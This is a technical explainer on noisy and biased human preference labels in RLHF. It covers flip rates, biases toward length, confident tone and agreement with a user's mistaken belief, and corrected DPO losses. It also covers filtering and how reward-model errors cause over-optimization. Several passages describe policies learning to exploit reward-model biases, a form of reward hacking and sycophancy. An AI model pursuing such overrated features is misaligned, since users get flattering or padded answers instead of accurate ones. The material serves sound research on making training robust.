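Most labels comparing A and B still favour A. But with equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted scores rank A, B and C by their average win rates, and B comes out ahead of A by 0.09. This happens because labellers easily see that B is better than C but sometimes wrongly choose C over A. Collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes the wrong order more certain.

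Differences in annotators' flip rates cause less trouble if each annotator labels a random sample of all the pairs, because only the average flip rate then matters. Four people with a flip rate of 5% and one who clicks at random average 14%, which requires about twice as many labels. The differences cause more trouble when annotators work on different subjects. If the flip rate is 5% on everyday questions and 30% on medical ones, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.28 and 0.76 respectively. The reward model would then penalize a medical mistake about one-third as much as an equally bad mistake about cooking.

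Sun and colleagues tested reward models on simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They used an existing reward model to provide the true scores for responses to prompts from HH-RLHF. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of 500 responses. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, Bradley–Terry models did better than simple classifiers, which treat each response separately and predict whether it won or lost its comparison. As errors became more common, the Bradley–Terry models' performance fell more than the classifiers' did.

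The researchers also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. Such responses tend to differ more in quality, so fewer labels are wrong. The resulting reward models were better, especially where responses to the same prompt were similar. However, the simulated annotator has a score for every response, so it can compare a poem with an answer about tax. A person may have no basis for that comparison, and the experiment doesn't show how often people would label such pairs incorrectly.

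### Errors that lean one way

In all of these simulations, errors are equally likely to favor long and short responses. Suppose instead that annotators who would prefer the shorter response mistakenly click on the longer one 30% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, and that the reverse mistake happens 5% of the time. If the shorter response is better in half of the comparisons and the longer one in the other half, the average flip rate is about 17.5%. Uniform flips at that rate would not change the order.

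Here, when two responses are equally good, the shorter one gets only 37.5% of the labels, so the reward model scores the longer one about 0.5 higher. A shorter response has to be better by 0.8 to get half the labels. If it is better by 0.5, it gets 45.5% of them, which gives it a 16% chance of a majority among 100 labels and a 0.2% chance among 1,000. Extra data therefore makes the reward model more likely to score the worse response higher.

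The same thing happens with confident tone, or with agreement when a user states a mistaken belief. Suppose a correction is truly better than an agreeable answer by 1 point, but annotators unconsciously add 4 points for agreement. Then 95% of labels favour the agreeable answer, and two annotators choose the same answer 91% of the time. Without the bias, they would do so only 61% of the time, so the biased labels would look better on a consistency check.

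A labeling error can teach the reward model the wrong feature only if the error is related to something in the model's input. The input doesn't include which response was on the left of the screen, so if an annotator clicks on the left without reading in 20% of comparisons, and the order is random, the result is a uniform flip rate of 10%. Length, tone and agreement with the user are all in the text, so if annotators' errors favor them, the reward model can learn to score them.

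The tolerance for flipped labels that Shen and colleagues found doesn't extend to human errors in general. They flipped labels whether the preferred response was long or short, so the errors largely cancelled across similar pairs. The original labels also came from people or language models, so any biases in those labels were present even at a flip rate of zero.

A biased reward model can score higher than an accurate one when both are tested on held-out labels from the same annotators. In the length example, on pairs where the shorter response is better by 0.5, a reward model that always picks the longer response matches 54.5% of the labels, while one that always picks the better response matches 45.5%. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, which can expose a bias only if its own answers don't share it.

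The rates in these examples are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how strongly human annotators lean towards length, tone or agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they studied in MultiPref, but that doesn't show which preferences were mistakes. Some people want a longer answer, and if they would still want it after reading both responses carefully, the reward model should learn that preference.

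### One score for several groups

The reward model's input also omits who supplied each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't in that input, such as the annotator's identity, a passing error of judgement, or the criterion she was asked to apply. Their theorem about Borda counts covers all of these, so it also describes the single reward learned from annotators who make no mistakes but want different things.

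One example is a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. The company asks users which responses are helpful. Most users come from high-income families and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

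Suppose that 60% of users are high-income students, 40% are low-income students, and everybody answers without error. Response A offers tips on application essays, and B explains the Pell Grant. High-income students value A more than B by 1 point, and low-income students value B more than A by 10. B's average benefit is therefore 3.4 points higher. But comparisons record only which response each person prefers, so A gets 60% of the labels and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than B.

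Now add response C, about student loans. High-income students rank the responses A, B, C, and low-income students rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C. If the labels are spread evenly over the three pairs, the averages are:

- 60% for A, which beats both B and C among high-income students only.
- 70% for B, which beats A 40% of the time and C every time.
- 20% for C, which beats only A, and only among low-income students.

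The reward model now puts B ahead of A by 0.31. No user's opinion of A or B has changed, and 60% still prefer A. The order reversed because the dataset now contains a response about loans. A developer who samples candidate responses from a different model could therefore get a different ranking from the same annotators, even with unlimited labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators also gain an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, high-income students who want A to rank first could claim to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%, below A's 60%.

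*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) says that standard methods average over differing preferences and so give subgroups inaccurate rewards. The college example shows that this is an average of wins, which can rank responses differently from the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit. That requires people to use the rating scale in the same way, which they often don't.

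A developer can't tell from anonymous votes whether a minority of labelers disagrees with the majority or made errors. Suppose labelers have a stable 60–40 split in preference. A developer who mistook this for a unanimous preference with 40% of the labels flipped would correct for the flips by raising the reward gap, which would erase the minority's view.

HH-RLHF itself has a hidden context because annotators judged some of its pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which criterion produced each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. Even without that information, its predictions were more uncertain where the two criteria conflicted.

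### What "noise" means in public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also estimate a high noise ratio for HH-RLHF in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran five datasets through Cleanlab, software that flags samples whose recorded label conflicts with a classifier's predictions, and used the share of flagged samples as the noise ratio.

| Dataset | Labels from | Original form of the labels | Flagged as noisy |
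|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | People and language models | Severity level, 0 to 3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness rating, 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Overall score, 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | Preference inferred from Reddit users' votes on two comments under the same post | 47.8% |

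A flag means only that a classifier rated the label as unlikely, and the paper reports no check of the flagged samples by people. The tenfold difference in flag rates therefore doesn't show that the annotators of HH-RLHF were wrong ten times as often as those of HelpSteer. UltraFeedback's labels didn't come from people.

The two datasets with very high estimates are also the two that consist of comparisons. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from single responses labelled good or bad. Ratings are easy to convert to such labels with a cut-off on the scale. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they converted the comparisons, but their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are about twice the number of pairs in its training set. This suggests they split each pair and labelled the winner good and the loser bad.

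Such a split would turn correct comparisons into apparent label errors. Suppose annotators judge every pair correctly, and half of the pairs contain two good responses and half contain two bad ones. After the split, one response in every good pair is labeled "bad", and one in every bad pair is labeled "good". A perfect judge of single responses would then contradict half of all the labels. The 39% may therefore be due more to the format than to annotators' mistakes.

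The 41% disagreement with HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels in *Tracing How Annotators Think* looks like confirmation, but disagreement isn't an error rate either.

A low estimate of label errors doesn't show that the labels are right. If HelpSteer's annotators consistently rated long responses too highly, the classifier would learn to predict those high ratings, and Cleanlab would be unlikely to flag them. It would be more likely to flag the rare low rating that a long, empty answer deserved.

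Pan and colleagues argue that error rates depend on the item, because complex and ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. But when they vary the noise in their experiments, they use two rates, the chance that a good label becomes bad and the chance that a bad one becomes good, each between 5% and 20%. They also treat the three datasets with few flags as reliable enough to serve as the truth. A bias that runs through a whole dataset would be in both the training and test labels, so the test would not reveal it.

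To estimate human error, a developer would need experts to judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. The sample has to include pairs that no software flagged, since shared mistakes are most likely to be among them. The developer should also record which response in each pair is longer, more confident or more agreeable to the user, because a reward model can learn very different things from two datasets with the same error rate.

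## Correcting for noisy labels

Suppose a developer learns from expert checks that 20% of her labels are wrong. If she has money left for more labels, she must decide whether to buy them for the pairs she already has or for new ones.

### Repeats or new pairs

If each pair has one right answer and annotators err independently, the majority of three labels is wrong whenever two or three of them are:

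$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Taking the majority of three labels roughly halves the 20% error rate but requires three times as many labels, which makes it inefficient for training. On a close pair, a label with error rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ error-free labels, so a single label is worth 0.36. A majority label is worth 0.63, or 0.21 for each of the three labels used. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises that only to 0.22. Even certainty about one pair is worth only one error-free label, or 0.33 for each of the three. At any other error rate, a majority of three is worth at most 2.25 single labels, so labelling three new pairs is still better.

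If annotators' preferences also differ and the developer trains on all three votes separately, each vote can keep its value of 0.36, but all three are on the same prompt.

Repeated labels make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce, as they may be in a specialist subject. They are also useful for test sets. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74% against labels with 20% errors, and adding test pairs makes that score more precise without bringing it closer to 90%. Against majority labels, the same model scores 82%.

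A developer also needs some pairs labelled more than once to estimate the error rate from agreement, or to find pairs on which people differ. With 500 pairs labelled twice and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points if all disagreement is error.

### Two corrected losses

The developer can also keep her labels and change the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the recorded winner minus the reward of the recorded loser, which is negative if the reward model scores the loser higher, and let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the plain loss. For DPO, $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap.

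Label smoothing treats each recorded label as right with probability $1-e$. Mitchell applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, and the result is known as conservative DPO, or cDPO:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(\Delta) = (1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) + e\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan aim instead to remove the average effect of the flips in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Their loss, robust DPO or rDPO, has to equal the plain loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips:

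$$(1-e)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(\Delta) + e\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)$$

The same condition must hold with $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(\Delta) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

Since $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, both losses become simple at $e = 0.2$:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = 0.8\,\ell(\Delta) + 0.2\,\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + 0.2\,\Delta$$

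$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = 1.33\,\ell(\Delta) - 0.33\,\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) - 0.33\,\Delta$$

The conservative loss penalizes wide gaps, whereas the robust loss rewards them. Flipped labels already shrink the fitted gap, and the conservative loss shrinks it further. It can stop a large network from becoming too confident about a single label, but it doesn't undo the effect of the flips. The table shows the fitted gap when the true gap is 1 and the developer sets $e = 0.2$ in both corrected losses.

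| Loss | Actual flip rate 10% | Actual flip rate 20% | Actual flip rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Conservative | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Robust | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The robust loss recovers the true gap only if the developer knows the flip rate. If she overestimates it, the fitted gap can become infinite. For example, with a true gap of 3 and 10% flips, the better response gets 86% of the labels, but a loss set for 20% flips allows for at most 80%, so no finite gap fits the data.

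The robust loss removes the bias from flipped labels, but it doesn't restore the lost information, and it also makes training noisier. A label for A and a label for B push the gap in opposite directions. When 20% of labels are flipped, the two pushes differ by 1 under the plain loss and by 1.67 under the robust loss, so the variance of the updates is 2.8 times as large. Flips at this rate raise the number of labels needed by the same factor.

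Large networks face another difficulty if each pair has only one label. The term $-0.33\,\Delta$ keeps lowering the loss as the gap widens, however wide it already is. When the label agrees with the reward model at a gap of 3, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.38, compared with 0.05 under the plain loss. A network that can memorize individual pairs will keep widening their gaps, including those with flipped labels.

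Correcting for label flips as if they were uniform can make a one-sided bias worse. In the earlier example of annotators whose mistakes favour length, the longer of two equally good responses scores 0.5 higher with the plain loss. A robust loss set to the average flip rate of 17.5% increases that difference to 0.8, because it widens every score gap, including those the bias created.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO tolerated noisy labels better than ordinary DPO and other heuristics in tests on film review generation and HH-RLHF.

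### Unbiased alignment

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the prediction instead of the label. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ of being truly preferred, the probability that a noisy label favours it is $(1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)+e$. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives

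$$\ell_{\text{unb}}(\Delta) = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

This is called the unbiased reward model (URM) loss when it uses an explicit reward model, and unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO) when it uses DPO's implicit reward gap. Christiano and colleagues had already used the same correction in 2017, with $e = 0.05$.

With unlimited data, UDPO and robust DPO fit the same gap whenever a finite one exists, but they weight surprising labels very differently. Suppose the policy favours the recorded loser by a gap of 3. At $e = 0.2$, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.95 under the plain loss, 1.29 under the robust loss and 0.12 under UDPO. Under UDPO, flipped labels therefore have little influence once the policy has learned the general pattern, but so do correct labels on exceptions to that pattern.

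Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, using the original labels and then versions with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. They tuned each method's settings separately and used GPT-5 to compare the fine-tuned models' answers with those of the model before preference training. The table gives win rates for Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF.

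| Labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 75.4% | 72.8% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% random flips | 68.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% | 81.2% |
| 40% random flips | 58.2% | 59.3% | 68.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% flips, more on close pairs | 68.7% | not tested | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| 40% flips, more on close pairs | 56.4% | not tested | 63.7% | 68.0% |

Conservative DPO barely differs from ordinary DPO, as expected, because its loss leaves the bias in place. UDPO leads in every row of the table, but another method, Dr. DPO, beat it by 82.9% to 77.2% in another experiment, which used Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped.

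Three people also judged the Qwen model's answers to 100 prompts after training with 40% flips. On these prompts, GPT-5 gave DPO a win rate of 62% and UDPO 71%, while the people gave them 62.6% and 67.6%. UDPO therefore led in both cases, but by 5 points with the human judges instead of 9. With only 100 prompts, chance can move a single win rate by about 9 points either way, so this check doesn't establish that people prefer UDPO's answers.

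To concentrate flips on close pairs, the researchers scored both responses with an ordinary reward model and made a flip more likely when the scores were similar. This is more realistic than uniform flips, but the flips are still artificial and don't favour length, tone or agreement with the user.

Only the first row uses human labels without added flips. UDPO's 8-point advantage there is encouraging, but it may not come from correcting errors. On the original TL;DR labels, Llama-3.2-3B scored 72.2% with DPO, 86.3% with UDPO and 86.5% with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap and doesn't model flips. The policies trained for three passes over the data, so part of the gain may come from limiting overconfidence.

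Wang and colleagues also argue that developers needn't know the flip rate, because setting $a$ too high does no harm. Their proof assumes that every pair has one response that everybody truly prefers, so the ideal gap is infinite anyway. They suggest $a = 0.8$ in a rescaled version of the loss, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%. At that setting, training keeps widening the gap in favor of any response with more than 56% of the labels, so UDPO would erase the minority's view in an error-free 60–40 split.

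### Optimal transport

A reward model can also learn to disregard labels that conflict with those on similar responses. Pan and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on single responses labelled good or bad and repeats four steps:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
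2. The reward model predicts a score for each response.
3. The algorithm matches recorded labels with predictions. A match costs more if the two responses are far apart or if the label and the prediction disagree.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels.

SelectiveRM matches only a share $\kappa$ of the data and leaves out the part that fits worst, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match everything. Suppose ten responses are nearly identical, and annotators labelled nine of them good and one bad. The reward model will predict that all ten are good, so under ordinary optimal transport the "bad" label has to match either a prediction it contradicts or a very different response. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the solution with the least total mismatch leaves that label out.

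Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets after flipping some of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, the mean squared error on unflipped test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on SafeRLHF. Most of the gain came from partial matching, which leaves some samples out. On SafeRLHF, partial matching reached 0.062 without using the distance between responses, while full matching with the distance reached only 0.072.

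The best $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the flip rate, so the developer again needs to estimate the flip rate. Because the flips were artificial, these tests show that the method finds labels that conflict with their neighbours, but not that it finds human mistakes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. Like Cleanlab, it might then flag the rare correct labels as errors.

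### Ratings beside the comparisons

The corrections so far use only the labels. Ratings can add information about the size of the gap, which comparisons measure poorly when the gap is large. The better response gets 99.3% of the votes at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so distinguishing the two gaps takes many votes, but one reasonably accurate pair of ratings might be enough.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the rating gap to DPO in two ways. Let $g$ be the winner's rating minus the loser's, and $\Delta_\pi$ the implicit gap:

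$$\ell_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta_\pi - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right), \qquad \ell_{\text{ML}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \frac{(g-\Delta_\pi)^2}{2V}$$

RDPO here stands for ratings DPO, not robust DPO. Its loss requires a wider implicit reward gap when the ratings are further apart, and a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. ML-RDPO adds a squared error that pulls the implicit reward gap towards the rating gap. $V$ is the assumed variance of the rating gaps, so a smaller $V$ means more trust in them. Because its two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings.

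The experiments used UltraFeedback, where a language model gave the ratings. Across three base models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons. ML-RDPO still beat DPO in one test with ratings for only half the data. The researchers also swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO's performance barely changed with $\beta_1 = 1/10$ but fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$, which puts four times as much weight on the ratings.

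These were artificial errors in a model's ratings, so the results provide little evidence about human ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that people's ratings often conflict with their comparisons, so a developer should start by giving the ratings a low weight.

### Response times

Annotators tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and recording the time takes almost no effort. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the response she values more. The drift speed $v$ equals the difference in value between the two responses. She chooses one response if the evidence reaches $b$ first and the other if it reaches $-b$ first. She picks the response with the higher value with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. With $b = \tfrac12$, the average decision time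 is 8% shorter when $v = 1$ than when the responses are equally good, 40% shorter when $v = 3$ and 80% shorter when $v = 10$.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use this relationship in *Preference Learning with Response Time* to design losses that combine choices with response times. They show that, when rewards are linear in the responses' features, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are used. Their experiments concern preferences over images.

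Response times could also help when annotators differ. In the college chatbot example, votes alone put the essay tips ahead of the Pell Grant information, even though the grant information brought more benefit on average. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) weight each choice by its response time. For very fast answers, halving the time roughly doubles the weight. They prove that the weighted average recovers the average difference in value, even if each anonymous person answers only once. In the example, the students who need the grant would answer much faster, so the estimate would approach the grant information's true lead of 3.4 points.

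The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary $b$, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. An annotator who clicks quickly to finish the batch has a low boundary, so the method would overestimate the strength of her preferences. Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from a quantity that depends mostly on the shortest response times, so careless clicks would distort that estimate too.

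Besides running simulations, they tested the use of response times on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimate of the average preference pointed in nearly the right direction without response times (cosine similarity to the target of about 0.994) and was slightly closer with them (about 0.998). These choices take little reading, but when annotators compare two long chatbot responses, most of the recorded time may be reading time, which depends on the length of the responses and on the annotator.

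### Ranking pairs by strength

*ResponseRank*, a method from Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, needs only the order of the times. It sorts comparisons by the strength of the preference, but only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as pairs judged by one annotator. Suppose a group contains two comparisons with reward gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the first preference seems stronger. The probability of that ranking is

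$$\frac{\exp(s_1)}{\exp(s_1)+\exp(s_2)+1} \times \frac{\exp(s_2)}{\exp(s_2)+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero. Training maximizes this probability, so it favours positive gaps for both recorded winners and a larger gap for the stronger preference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. The researchers then tested it on MultiPref, with real human labels and no added flips. They compared three signals of strength on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on data unlike the training set:

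- Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry.
- The annotators' own statement that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response time performed poorly, even after the researchers grouped pairs by length.

Annotators in MultiPref also had to state the strength of their preference and justify it, which may have made the recorded times less informative. The result is still a reason not to rely on times until someone shows a benefit on language-model responses. The small gain from stated strength is consistent with the gain of about one point from Nvidia's scaled loss.

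Agreement between annotators is the most useful signal here, but it requires repeated labels. With it, the reward model matched Bradley–Terry's final score on about 30% fewer pairs. That saving alone wouldn't offset the extra labels, since 70 pairs with four labels each need 280 labels, while 100 pairs with one label each need 100. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test whether spreading the same number of labels over four times as many pairs would do better. A developer who already has several labels per pair should use their agreement, but these results don't show that collecting repeated labels for this purpose is worthwhile.

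### What a filter removes

The simplest correction is to delete doubtful pairs before training. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs are easy, with 5% errors, and 200 are hard, with 30% errors. Deleting the hard pairs removes 60 of the 100 errors and lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%. It loses only 5% of the dataset's information, as measured by $(1-2e)^2$.

That loss is small only if the reward model learns the same things from easy and hard pairs. If the hard pairs are the only ones about drug interactions, the filter removes all the data on that subject, including 140 correct labels. Giving the hard pairs less weight would keep some of that information, and sending them to experts would improve it.

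Filters can also remove people's views. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer blunt feedback, 30% always prefer gentle feedback, and nobody makes mistakes. The fitted gap is 0.85. If a filter deletes half of the labels that contradict the reward model, the share for blunt feedback rises to 82% and the gap to 1.54. Retraining and filtering again raises the gap to 2.23. The remaining labels are more consistent each time, so the dataset looks cleaner even as it loses more of the minority's views. SelectiveRM carries the same risk, because a minority's labels, like errors, conflict with the labels on similar responses. Pan and colleagues couldn't detect this in their tests, because they counted as errors only the labels they had flipped themselves.

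A developer can check a filter by showing some of the deleted pairs to the same annotators again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers. If annotators slip on 20% of labels, they should change about 80% of the labels that were slips and 20% of those that expressed a real preference. If they change 30% of the deleted labels, only about one in six was a slip, and the filter has mostly removed real preferences.

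## How label errors change the trained model's behaviour

No correction removes every error from a reward model, and the remaining errors do more harm in training than in a test. A test mostly covers typical responses, whereas training favours the responses with the highest scores, which are more likely to be overrated than responses in general.

### Picking the best of sixteen

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned score. Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The learned score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is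 on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response has an average learned score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that score on average. The chosen response is therefore 1.25 better than the average response, and the reward model overrates it by 1.25, even though the model's errors average zero over all responses.

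If the error's standard deviation is $s$ times that of quality, the average gain in true quality is $1.77/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Random label flips increase $s$. A flip rate of 25% halves the better response's lead in the labels, so chance errors in the fitted gaps become about twice as large relative to the gaps. If $s$ was 0.5 with clean labels, the flips raise it to 1 and reduce the gain from 1.58 to 1.25.

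Errors of this kind reduce how much optimization improves quality, but they never cause it to lower quality. With 1,024 candidates, the chosen response has an average learned score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3.

Errors that grow at extreme scores can reverse it. Suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly right. The remaining one, perhaps a list that keeps repeating itself, has a true quality of −2 but receives a score of 10.

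| Candidates | Average learned score of the chosen response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | −0.1 |

With 16 candidates, an overrated list appears 1.6% of the time. With 1,024, one appears 64% of the time and wins whenever it does. Yet this reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, compared with only 75% for the one with normally distributed errors. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization a reward model can withstand.

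True quality can also fall if the errors favour a feature that the policy can easily add. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the starting model writes, but reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of response common. In the earlier example, where annotators' mistakes favour length, the reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses about 0.5 higher. If the starting model writes both equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes the longer one about 150 times as often. If every extra paragraph adds 0.5 to the learned score and takes 0.2 from true quality, ten extra paragraphs raise the score by 5 and lower quality by 2. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it penalizes useful changes just as heavily.

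### Flipped labels in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) saw over-optimization when they trained on comparisons by 16 crowdworkers. As PPO or best-of-n sampling raised the learned reward, people preferred the model's responses to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 more often at first, then less often. No decline appeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels instead. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's labels were too consistent to cause one. A GPT-4 label contradicted the majority of three others in about 10% of cases, compared with 35% for a person's label.

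Researchers separately varied the source of the labels and whether they contained added random errors. The labels came from either one GPT-4 prompt or 13 simulated annotators, which combined three language models with different prompts. The researchers either left the labels unchanged or flipped some at random, then fitted a reward model to each set and used it for best-of-n sampling. Without added flips, the simulated win rate kept rising with the number of candidates, with either one annotator or 13. The added flips produced most of the over-optimization, which was strongest when flips were combined with 13 annotators.

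The experiment compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Over-optimization increased roughly in step with the flip rate, and 25% was the lowest tested rate that caused it. That threshold is specific to this experiment, which collected comparisons on only 10,000 instructions. At a flip rate of 25%, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones, so a developer with more data might not see over-optimization at that rate, and one with less data might see it at a lower one.

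The choice of labels also affected how people judged the final policies. The starting model won 44% of comparisons with Davinci003. Its win rate was 43% after PPO on the 13 simulated annotators' labels with 25% flips, 50% after PPO on the consistent GPT-4 labels, and 55% after PPO on human labels. The two simulated sets also used different annotators, so the flips may not explain the whole seven-point difference between them. The human labels were inconsistent but gave the best policy, which suggests that consistency matters less than whether the labels reflect what people want.

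### Several reward models instead of one

If chance errors cause the trouble, reward models trained separately should make different mistakes, so a response that only one of them rates highly is suspect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with groups of five small reward models. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true scores and flipped 25% of the training labels in one version of the data. They combined the five scores for each response by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

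Suppose response A receives scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, while response B receives 1.5 from all five. A wins on the mean, by 2 to 1.5. B wins on the lowest score, by 1.5 to 1. A's variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean lowers its score to 0, and B wins again.

With flipped labels, best-of-n sampling on the mean still led to over-optimization, but neither of the cautious rules did, even with 12,500 candidates. Final true scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final true score.

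Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single model with three output layers performed about as well as a full ensemble of three.

Neither method would catch an error that all the reward models share. Coste and colleagues trained all five on the same labels, varying only the order of the data and the random starting point of the final layer. If annotators had favoured longer responses, all five models would probably have overrated them, and their agreement would have made the scores seem reliable.

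### How fast performance falls as noise rises

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much label noise harms policies trained with DPO. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on summarization and dialogue, and scored each trained policy by how often its response beat the starting model's. An 11-billion-parameter reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged these comparisons.

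Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the number of labels needed also rises fastest as the flip rate approaches 50%.

Policies trained on labels with 45% noise still beat the starting model more than half of the time, and training made the model worse only when the labels were completely random. An improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

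Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affected close pairs, and found no significant difference in performance at the same error rate. None of the three kinds of noise favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't show that only the error rate matters. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help, and sometimes lowered performance further. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped when the errors were mostly on close pairs, but not when the flips were uniform. The best filter removed more than half of the data. It took its confidence values from the same reward model that defined the right answers, so a developer without such a model should expect a smaller benefit.

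### A theory of what survives the noise

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove conditions under which DPO and related methods still work when trained on noisy labels. They measure error as the share of new pairs on which the trained policy's implicit reward gap has the wrong sign.

Their theory treats each prompt as a point on a sphere, given by the language model's internal representation. The prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferred answers. The number $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of samples and $e$ the flip rate. With high probability, the error is at most

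$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad e \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

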